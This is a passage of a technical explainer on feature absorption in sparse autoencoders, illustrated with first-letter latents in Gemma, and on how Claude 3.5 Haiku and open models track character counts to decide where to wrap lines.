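Some latents detected first letters well, but no autoencoder's latents reached the F1 of the linear probes. In sparser autoencoders (low L0), a letter's latent was rarely active on tokens that didn't start with that letter, but it missed many that did (high precision, low recall). At high L0, recall was higher but precision was lower. On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

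These averages hide differences between letters. The latent for Z did best at the lowest L0 available, while many other letters did best at around 30 to 50. No single sparsity therefore gives good latents for the whole alphabet.

Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer depends on these latents. They set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its average strength on tokens that start with it. With the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, this often made Gemma name the new letter. Like Watkins and Bloom's addition experiment on GPT-J, this is evidence that the model uses these directions. But the effect varied by token, from a complete switch to almost no change.

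### The latent that misses " short"

In one Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. If it were never active on other tokens, that score would mean it misses about a third of the tokens that start with S.

One of the tokens latent 6510 misses is " short", although the probe classifies it as an S-word and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short" such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

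The researchers then removed latents from the reconstruction one at a time and measured the effect on Gemma's answer. Their measure m was the logit of the correct letter y minus the average logit of the other 25 letters:

m = g[y] − (1/25) Σ g[l], summed over the letters l other than y

Removing latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. This effect could come from the latent's S component, or from information about the word's identity, which later layers might use to look up its first letter. The effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated with the S probe's direction projected out of the latent's decoder direction, so Gemma's answer depended on the part of latent 1085 that points along the general S direction.

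Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The "short" latent has absorbed the S direction, so the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on " short", an exception its label doesn't mention. The gap comes from the autoencoder, which divides up the vector for " short" differently from the vectors for other S-words. Gemma's vector for " short" contains the S direction like that of any other S-word, which is why the probe can find it.

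Absorption may also explain some of the uneven results in the editing experiment. Latent 6510 is already zero on " short", so setting it to zero changes nothing and leaves the S component that latent 1085 adds. The researchers didn't check whether the tokens that resisted editing were the ones with absorbed letters.

### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption lowers the L1 cost, the sum of the latents' strengths that training penalises, without raising the reconstruction error.

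Suppose the vector for " short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and w for the word "short". The autoencoder could use one latent for each direction, both with a strength of 1. Or it could give the "short" latent the merged direction d = (s + w)/√2, which also has length 1. This latent alone would then reconstruct the whole vector with a strength of √2, about 1.41, because √2 × d = s + w.

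| For the token " short" | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the "starts with S" latent | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of the "short" latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must be silent on " short" but active on other S-words. An encoder vector of s − w achieves both. On " short" it gives (s − w)·(s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0. On an S-word with a different word direction v, at right angles to s and w, it gives (s − w)·(s + v) = 1. The latent's decoder direction can remain exactly s, which is why the latent looks clean to anyone who compares that direction with the probe.

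The absorbed solution also has a lower L1 penalty when averaged over all text. Suppose the S direction is present in 25% of inputs and the "short" direction in 5%, always together with S. (The word "short" is far rarer in real text.) The average penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 with absorption. Training can reach the absorbed solution gradually, because every partial transfer of the S direction to the "short" latent lowers the penalty. *A is for Absorption* gives a general proof along these lines, except that it lets the merged direction be longer than 1, so the penalty on " short" falls from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41.

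The researchers also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known directions, using the frequencies above for the first two. When all four directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. When the second occurred only with the first, the latent for the first direction stayed inactive whenever the second was present, as in Gemma.

Real directions vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment while varying the strength of the first direction. The second latent still absorbed it, but could no longer match its strength exactly, and the first latent made up the difference. With both directions at strength 1, the second latent activated at 1.27 and the first at only 0.22, for an L1 norm of 1.49. When the first direction's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate. They call this pattern partial absorption. It also occurred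 when the second direction appeared without the first 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require the second direction to always appear with the first.

Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Some newer autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, either for each token (TopK) or on average over a batch of tokens (BatchTopK). Absorption still helps them, because representing " short" with one latent leaves another free to reduce the error elsewhere. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on artificial data absorbed the first direction very clearly.

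### Measuring absorption, first version

A latent can be silent on a token for reasons other than absorption. The autoencoder may have split the concept into two sensible latents, or it may have missed the token. In one autoencoder for layer 0 of Gemma, for example, latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those that begin with a capital "L". Each misses about half of the concept, but together they cover it, and the division isn't misleading. Measuring absorption therefore requires first finding all the main latents for a letter.

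1. **Choose the best k latents.** The researchers train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then train an ordinary probe on only those k. This is k-sparse probing.
2. **Detect splitting.** They raise k one step at a time. If going from k to k + 1 raises the F1 by more than 0.03, they count the new latent as another main latent. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and no later step added as much as 0.01. For N, even the second latent made hardly any difference.
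3. **Find the missed tokens.** These are the tokens on which every main latent is silent although the linear probe recognises the letter. If a letter has more than 200 of them, the researchers take a random 200.
4. **Find the responsible latent.** For each missed token, they estimate how much removing each active latent would change m. They use the same method of averaging slopes that Hiraoka and Inui used to score neurons. The token counts as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.
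5. **Calculate the rate.** The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly as having the letter.

Suppose the S probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens that start with S. The main S latent does not activate on 120 of them, and 40 of those pass the test in step 4. The absorption rate is therefore 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The other 80 misses have another cause or no clear cause.

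By this measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including the L1 and TopK autoencoders they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and the L1 ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B. The rate varied a lot from letter to letter and showed no clear pattern by layer. It was higher in sparser autoencoders and in those with more latents. This fits the explanation above. An autoencoder with 16,000 latents doesn't have enough to give every word its own, so it still uses the general S latent for rarer S-words. One with 65,000 can give more words their own latents, and each of these can absorb the S feature.

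The researchers chose the thresholds after looking at the data, but they report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 in step 4 would work about as well. The lead for " short" is far above that range.

The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because the test ignores cases in which the main latent is weakly active or two latents share the absorbed direction. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then Gemma's attention has moved the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, so removing latents at the word has no effect on the answer. In an activation-patching experiment on a sample prompt, the move happened around layer 18. This gives the depth of the move in a larger model than GPT-2 Small, but doesn't identify the attention heads that perform it.

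### The version in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, including a version of this test adapted to work at every layer. Chanin worked on the adapted version, which finds the main latents in the same way but replaces the experiments on the model's answers with a calculation on the vector itself.

If latent i has strength f_i and decoder direction d_i, and p is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the latent contributes f_i (d_i·p) to the letter's direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A that of all other latents with a positive contribution. The test applies to tokens that the probe classifies correctly and for which M is smaller than x·p, the amount of the letter's direction in the model's own vector. The token's score is

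absorption = A / (A + M)

All other tokens that the probe classifies correctly score 0, and the final result is the average. Suppose that on " short" the S latent contributes 3 and the "short" latent contributes 6. The score is 6 / 9, or 0.67. The original test would not have counted this token, because the S latent is active.

The new test takes less compute and catches partial absorption, but unlike the old one, it doesn't provide evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction. With its standard settings, it also counts every latent that points even slightly towards the probe. If the S latent contributes 9 of the 10 units in an S-word's vector and twenty unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each, the token scores 1 / 10 although no latent has absorbed anything. A score of zero is therefore an unrealistic target. Percentages from the two tests aren't comparable, because the old test measures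 a share of tokens and the new one measures a share of the letter's direction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. On Gemma, absorption again fell as L0 rose. Unrelated latents can't explain that trend, since more of them are active at a higher L0. Absorption also grew with the number of latents in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder.

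### Three designs that should absorb less

A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its latents in nested sets. Each set, from the smallest to the full set, is trained to reconstruct the vector as well as possible using only the latents in that set. General latents tend to end up in the smallest set because they are useful for the most tokens.

The " short" example shows why this should discourage absorption. Suppose the smallest set contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent is active on " short", the smallest set reconstructs s and misses only w, for a squared error of 1. If the S latent is inactive, the set misses both, for a squared error of 2. Absorption still lets the full set use one fewer active latent, but it now increases the error of the smallest set.

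Matryoshka had the best absorption scores of the seven sparse autoencoder designs in SAEBench at L0 values from 40 to 200, the range researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues reported that it beat other designs by 30 to 40% on this test and on one that removes unwanted correlations from a classifier. The original design, which uses an L1 penalty, had the most absorption.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each latent can have a parent latent, and it can be active only when its parent is. If "short" were a child of "starts with S", the S latent would have to be active whenever the "short" latent was. Tree SAE is also trained to reconstruct the vector level by level, with a loss like Matryoshka's, and during training it regularly moves latents that have stopped being active to new parents.

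Among autoencoders with about 24,000 latents trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE and Matryoshka had about the same first-letter absorption, and both had less than TopK. With 6,000 latents, Tree SAE did better than Matryoshka.

It is a little surprising that an explicit hierarchy adds so little at the larger size, but each latent in the tree has only one parent. "Short" begins with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. If its latent's parent represents adjectives, the tree doesn't prevent the latent from absorbing the S direction. Even if the parent represents S, partial absorption remains possible because the parent only has to be active, however weakly.

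The tree also doesn't guarantee that parent and child are related. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times and dates, active on words like "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual criterion counts how often two latents are active together, so a latent for political words looked like its child. Their loss makes such pairs less likely, but they acknowledge that some remain.

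The third design, SASA, learns groups of directions instead of single directions and limits the number of active groups. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) introduce it in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing evidence that models represent some concepts in several dimensions. The months of the year, for example, lie on a ring, which an autoencoder with one direction per latent must split among several latents. On GPT-2 Small, SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active on each token.

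SASA should also have less to gain from absorption, because using more directions from an active group doesn't count further against sparsity. The table compares it with BatchTopK, which had the lowest first-letter absorption of the single-direction designs tested. "Full" absorption requires the main latents to be below an activation threshold, and "mean" absorption includes partial cases. The last two rows are explained below.

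| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Model performance recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Interpretability score | 87.7% | 83.2% |

On Mistral-7B, full absorption fell from 17.0% to 4.4% and mean absorption from 66.1% to 25.9%. The baseline was an older published autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the design that did worst on absorption in SAEBench, so the GPT-2 comparison is fairer.

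Even on GPT-2, it isn't clear that grouping directions is why SASA shows less absorption. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the group size from six directions to two, mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, still far below BatchTopK's 25.3%. A larger group would help little if a first letter is a single direction, but then much of SASA's advantage on this test must come from something else. It may come from training, because SASA had normalised inputs and learning-rate warm-up, and the other designs didn't. The scoring may also favour SASA. The first-letter test treats each direction in a group as a separate latent, and all six are active whenever the group is, so a main latent is less likely to be completely inactive.

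Studies also rank the older designs differently. In Dalili and Mahdavi's test on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK absorbed less than Matryoshka, the reverse of the SAEBench result on Gemma. Model size could matter, since Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 Small. But Cao and colleagues also used GPT-2 Small and found Matryoshka better than TopK. They tested L0 values from 32 to 80, whereas Dalili and Mahdavi used 120. Matryoshka's advantage may be largest at low L0, where there is most absorption to prevent. In SAEBench, the advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200.

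### What lower absorption costs

The most common drawback is worse reconstruction. Researchers measure reconstruction by replacing the model's vectors with the autoencoder's version of them and checking how well the model still predicts text. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as with the original vectors, and 0% means it does as badly as with the vectors set to zero. SASA scores 98.7% and BatchTopK 99.7%, so SASA loses about four times as much (1.3% against 0.3%). Matryoshka also reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK in SAEBench, especially at an L0 below 100.

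This tradeoff is expected. Absorption lets an autoencoder reach the same reconstruction with fewer latents, so one that avoids it has fewer left for everything else. Of the designs Cao and colleagues compared, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which picks latents one at a time to explain whatever the previous ones left over, reconstructed GPT-2's vectors best but was clearly worse than TopK on absorption.

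Tree SAE is the exception, with better reconstruction than both TopK and Matryoshka. But Cao and colleagues report that it has many more latents that never become active than other designs do, because a latent under the wrong parent has little chance to learn.

SASA was also less interpretable. In this test, a language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will. SASA scored 83.2%, below all three single-direction designs, which scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that it is hard for one description to cover a group that contains several related concepts. Matryoshka had the highest score, so a design can have both low absorption and clear descriptions.

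Increasing the number of latents involves the same kind of trade-off. In SAEBench, larger autoencoders generally reconstructed better and had latents that were easier to describe, but they also showed more absorption. The same held for Gemma Scope autoencoders with up to a million latents. A researcher who chose an autoencoder by reconstruction and ease of description would pick one whose "starts with S" latent fails to activate on more tokens that start with S.

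### Do first letters stand for other concepts?

Absorption should occur with any concept that implies a more general one, not just with spelling, because it also appeared in artificial data whose directions had no meaning. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of pigs and mammals, or red and colour. An autoencoder could activate one fewer latent on "pig" by leaving its "mammal" latent off.

The amount of absorption may well differ for other concepts, though. Dalili and Mahdavi measured it for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, using ordinary text instead of a vocabulary list. BatchTopK's mean absorption was 55.2%, about twice its first-letter score. Matryoshka had the lowest absorption of the single-direction designs, at 46.4%, although BatchTopK had done better on first letters. SASA scored 23.9%, but the comparison somewhat favours it, because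 the test scores each SASA group of six directions as one unit and the other designs latent by latent. Group size also mattered much more than it did for first letters. With groups of two, SASA's absorption rose to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's.

First letters are therefore a poor guide to which design is best for a concept with several dimensions, such as the months. They are also unusually easy to label, because a token has exactly one first letter, the same in every sentence. Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents that are supposed to detect bias or deception, where a failure to activate could do real harm. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on its context, so a list of tokens can't supply the correct labels.

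SAEBench also tests how well a single latent can identify concepts that depend on context, such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the language of a document. The design with an L1 penalty, which was worst on first-letter absorption, did best on this test when it had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The scores were close together and noisy, so the result may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that an autoencoder with little first-letter absorption will also have the best latents for other concepts.

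## Keeping count of the characters in a line

In some texts, such as source code, old emails and scanned court rulings, every line fits within a fixed width. To predict the line breaks in such a text, a model has to add up the lengths of the tokens in each line, but it doesn't need to know their letters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count.

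### The line-wrapping task

One of their prompts has an unstated limit of 50 characters per line. Its third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". A space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the right prediction is " tin".

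To get both prompts right, a model needs four quantities, none of which it receives as input:

- the length of each token in the line
- the character count, meaning the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token
- the line width, which it has to infer from earlier lines
- the length of the word it is about to write

This section covers the first two. The next covers how Haiku compares the count with the line width and determines whether the next word fits.

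Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line at every width. Much smaller models can learn the task too. The researchers cite earlier work in which line-breaking was among the 400 most prominent skills of a model with 70 million parameters.

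### Ten latents for 150 counts

A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1, the second layer, predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in the count that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect. Haiku could still store the count along a curved path rather than a single direction, because the probe needs only some direction along which the count rises, and a curved path can have one.

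The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, to find a more complicated representation. They calculated the average activation of each of its 10 million latents at every character count and found ten that rise and fall smoothly as the line gets longer. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two of the ten were active, one that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and one that responds to counts of about 45 to 65.

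For most character counts, two of the ten latents are active, and their relative strengths narrow down the position. The latents' ranges get wider as the count grows, so Haiku's estimate is more precise near the start of a line than near the end of a long one. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons in mouse brains that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

Crosscoders of different sizes produced latents with very similar ranges, so the ten latents are less likely to be an accident of one training run. Some of the latents also depend on the line width. Three cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at all widths, one is more active on wide lines and one is more active near the end of the line.

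### The character count manifold

The ten latents seem to be pieces of one continuous shape. To see this shape, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, giving one average vector for each of 150 counts. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation. In this six-dimensional subspace, the 150 vectors lie in order of count along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

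This curve is the character count manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space up close, and a curve is a one-dimensional manifold. The curve winds through six dimensions, but the count alone determines a point on it. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from only the ten latents, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

A classifier trained with one set of weights for each character count from 1 to 150 had a typical error of about five characters after layer 1. Its estimates became more precise over the next few layers.

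### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between using few dimensions and representing the count precisely. If each count had its own dimension, Haiku would need 150 dimensions to represent one number. With a single dimension, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it leaves only the vectors' angles to distinguish the counts, and a straight line of any length spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin. A curve through a few dimensions can keep its points at similar distances from the origin and still separate them.

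Representing the counts in only a few dimensions has a side effect that the researchers call ringing. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again.

A simplified version of one of their models shows why. Place 150 counts evenly around a circle and give the count at angle θ this five-dimensional vector:

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

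Each vector has length 1, and the cosine similarity of two vectors whose angles differ by Δ is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

Counts 10 apart have a similarity of 0.83, and counts 30 apart have a similarity of 0. The similarity falls to −0.25 at 45 apart, then rises to 0.2 at 75 apart, where the counts are on opposite sides of the circle. With more dimensions, these unwanted similarities could shrink to almost nothing.

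The researchers got the same pattern from a simulation that used no formula for the curve. They put 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, which shows that ripples are to be expected whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions. It doesn't show that Haiku's curve is the best possible one, because the researchers chose in advance which counts should be similar. A curve made only of sine and cosine waves fits Haiku's vectors slightly less well than PCA does, partly because it ignores the widening ranges.

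### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether Haiku uses this curve when it breaks lines.

In the first experiment, they set the part of the residual stream in the character count subspace to zero at one early layer. As a control, they did the same with a random subspace of equal size. Removing the character count subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. The small effect on other tokens suggests that the subspace holds no other important information, although models often store several things in overlapping directions.

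The second experiment changed the count to a chosen value. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the average vector for another count c:

patched x = x − μ_42 + μ_c

They changed the count at three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens, " also" and " called", keeping the count at " also" six characters lower so that the two stayed consistent. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough.

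This is a stronger test than the subtraction experiments on GPT-J's first letters, because patching in a particular count should produce a particular answer. However, the researchers report it for a single prompt. The average vector for a count of 60 also contains whatever else is typical of tokens at that point in a line, such as the number of tokens since the newline. If Haiku used the number of tokens as well as the number of characters, the patch would change both.

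### Token lengths

The count starts from the lengths of single tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the rows of Haiku's embedding matrix by token length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle, with a smaller wave in a third direction. These three directions accounted for 70% of the variation. Hiraoka and Okazaki's probes likewise predicted token length from the embeddings of LLaMA2-7B. A linear probe may read length poorly from a circular arrangement.

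In layer 0, the crosscoder has latents for short, medium and long tokens, with overlapping ranges. Some common tokens activate none of them. The researchers suspect that this is due to feature absorption by latents for those particular tokens.

### How one attention head could count

Next, attention heads have to add up the lengths along the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads' outputs affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs' outputs do, so they left the MLPs out of their analysis.

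In principle, a single head could do the job. Suppose it puts all its attention on the last newline by default, and moves a fixed share α to each token that follows. After j tokens, the newline has 1 − αj left. If the head copies nothing from the newline, and from each token copies a vector v multiplied by the token's length n_i, its output is

Σ α n_i v = α N v

where N is the character count. With α = 0.05, a line of 39 characters gives 1.95v and a line of 78 characters gives 3.9v.

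This head would have no attention left to assign after 1/α tokens, or 20 in the example. Its output would also lie along a single direction, with the loss of precision described above. Haiku's heads do attend to the newline by default, but each gives only a rough estimate over part of the line.

### How Haiku's heads share the work

Five heads in layer 0 do most of the counting. A typical one attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The heads make this switch after different numbers of tokens.

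The head's output depends on where it attends. If it attends only to the newline, the line must still be short, and the head raises the scores of low counts. If it doesn't attend to the newline at all, the line must have at least a certain number of tokens. The head multiplies that number by the average token length, a little over four characters, and raises the scores of counts around the result. It then adjusts this estimate for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

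The researchers describe one head, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0), in detail:

- It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens. While it does, it raises the scores of counts from 5 to 20 and lowers those from 30 to 80.
- Once it no longer attends to the newline, there are about eight tokens in the line, so its default estimate is 40.
- If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it raises counts from 10 to 35 and lowers those above 40. If they have five or more, it does the opposite.
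- In between, it mixes the two estimates in proportion to its attention.

### One line, token by token

The example is "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and", a line from the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. Each word and each comma in the table is assumed to be one token. The attention figures, which fall steadily from the fourth token to the eighth, are invented to match the description of L0H1. The estimate uses 40 for the default and 12 for the newline, which is near the middle of the range from 5 to 20.

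| Token | Length | True count | Attention on the newline | L0H1's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 100% | 12 |
| ␣new | 4 | 5 | 100% | 12 |
| ␣nation | 7 | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| , | 1 | 13 | 100% | 12 |
| ␣conceived | 10 | 23 | 75% | 19 |
| ␣in | 3 | 26 | 50% | 26 |
| ␣Liberty | 8 | 34 | 25% | 33 |
| , | 1 | 35 | 0% | 40 |
| ␣and | 4 | 39 | 0% | 40 |

The estimate at " conceived", for example, is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 40 = 19. The real head mixes vectors rather than numbers, so its output would be a spread of scores around these values.

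The estimate is good here because the tokens are close to average length. At " and", three of the last eight tokens are short and three are long, so the corrections roughly cancel. The default would be far too high for a line like "so it is up to us to do it", which also has nine tokens but only 26 characters. Every token in that line has fewer than four characters, so the correction pushes the estimate down towards the range from 10 to 35, where the true count lies.

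The head fails on longer lines. If the Gettysburg line continued for nine more tokens and reached 78 characters, L0H1 would no longer attend to the newline at either " and" or the new end, so it would give its default estimate of 40 at both. A head that attends to the newline over a longer distance can distinguish the two positions, because it would still attend mostly to the newline at " and" but not nine tokens later.

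### Adding the heads together

Each head adds its scores to the residual stream, and the count with the highest total is the estimate. In the directions of the count classifier, the output of a single layer-0 head varies almost entirely along one line. A head's output is linear in the vectors it attends to, so one head can't create much curvature by itself. Different heads' lines point in different directions, and the sum of the heads' outputs bends into the curve of the character count manifold.

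The five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters. The actual errors are probably smaller, because short counts are more common in the test texts.

The heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure. Like the layer-0 heads, they use the lengths of the tokens they attend to, but they can also use the estimates that layer 0 wrote at those tokens. Their outputs are curved, and the vectors for neighbouring counts become easier to tell apart with each layer up to layer 3.

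This account is detailed for L0H1 but more general for the rest, and it misses part of the computation because it leaves out the MLPs. The researchers also say little about how Haiku handles its own uncertainty about the count. They made little progress at first, when they used only probes and patching, because they were training probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent separately, such as a blend of position and line width. They found the right quantities only after the crosscoder's latents pointed to them.

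### Do open models count the same way?

Haiku is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on it. Two web reports from 2026 describe searches for the same curve in open models. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026) is an unfinished draft from January, with plots for Llama 3.1 8B and placeholder text where the findings should be. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) is a complete report from February by two researchers at the company T-Tech. It covers models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

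Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 web documents without newlines and wrapped them at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where the line should end, and counted any token that contains a newline as correct. They then trained linear probes on every layer to predict the character count and applied PCA to the average vectors at the best layer. For Gemma-3 and GPT-2, the table gives accuracy as a range over several model sizes.

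| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe's R² | Layer | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

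The report reproduces the main geometric finding in the stronger models, where the average vectors lie in order along a smooth curve in a few dimensions. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma-2 have latents whose activations peak at particular counts, and the 20 latents most sensitive to position together cover almost the whole line. Projecting the vectors onto the directions of the selected latents gave nearly the same curve. Automatically written descriptions of these latents often left out their role in counting.

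Model size doesn't explain which models can predict newlines. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of them, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in training text are the cause, though they didn't test this. Having a character count that a probe can read isn't enough to predict newlines well either, since the probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, which was far better at the task.

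In most of these models, three directions hold nearly all of the variation, while Haiku needed six for 95%. Also unlike in Haiku, the best layer was never one of the first two. The choice of texts may partly explain these differences. Every line was 150 characters wide, so the number of characters so far determines the number remaining, and a probe for one could be reading the other. Haiku computes the number remaining in later layers than the number so far. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, which separates the two quantities.

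The researchers also didn't test the counting algorithm. T-Tech describes its probes as correlational, and the researchers didn't examine individual heads or change the count to see whether the models' predictions would change too.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) add a causal test on Gemma 3 4B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters. The smooth spiral appeared only at layers 18 to 22 of 34, which matches T-Tech's best layer for this model, so using a single width can't fully explain the late peak. In the early layers, the average vectors were closer to a straight line, with the later counts squeezed together at one end.

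Yet changing the count subspace affected Gemma's predictions most in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral appears. Gemma may form a cruder count in these early layers, and the spiral may be a later version of that count with less effect on the predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at the latents of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates an MLP. They picked the eight latents at layer 20 with the cleanest peaks at particular counts, and seven each closely followed the activity of a single neuron in Gemma's MLP. So individual neurons in Gemma already respond to particular stretches of a line, and the transcoder mostly copies them. Switching off such neurons reduced Gemma's accuracy on newlines only slightly.

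## Deciding where the line must end

A character count helps Haiku decide where to end a line only if Haiku can compare it with a line width. In the aluminum prompt, the count after "called" is 42. Haiku should break the line there if the width is 50 but not if it is 60, and the text doesn't state the width.

### Inferring the width from earlier lines

Each finished line sets a lower and an upper limit on the width. Its last word fitted, so the width is at least the length of the line. The next word didn't fit, so the width is less than the length of the line plus a space and that word. The first line of the aluminum prompt, "After gallium was ruled out due to melting point.", has 49 characters, and " the" would have made it 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. The second line has 47 characters and doesn't narrow the range further.

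The word "aluminum" would take the third line to 51 characters, or 52 with a period. Even perfect reasoning can't rule out that the word fits, so the 0.79 probability Haiku gives the newline isn't necessarily too low.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the line width at newline tokens, where some crosscoder latents respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. Like the latents for the character count, each covers a range of lengths and overlaps with its neighbours. Haiku seems to compute these lengths in much the same way as it counts characters within a line, but with a partly different set of heads. The counting heads rely on attending to the last newline, and this probably has to work differently when the current token is itself a newline.

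The researchers didn't find out how Haiku combines the lengths of several lines. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent lines. For lines of 49 and 47 characters, the longest is 49 and a plain average is 48. In cleanly wrapped text, the longest line gives the better estimate of the width because no line exceeds the width. But a single overlong line, such as one containing a web address, would make that estimate too high for the rest of the document.

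### Turning one curve to meet another

An attention head compares two positions by turning the vector at the current position into a query and the vector at an earlier position into a key. It uses a separate learned matrix for each. The score is their dot product, and a softmax turns the scores for all positions into attention weights:

score = (x_now W_Q) · (x_newline W_K)

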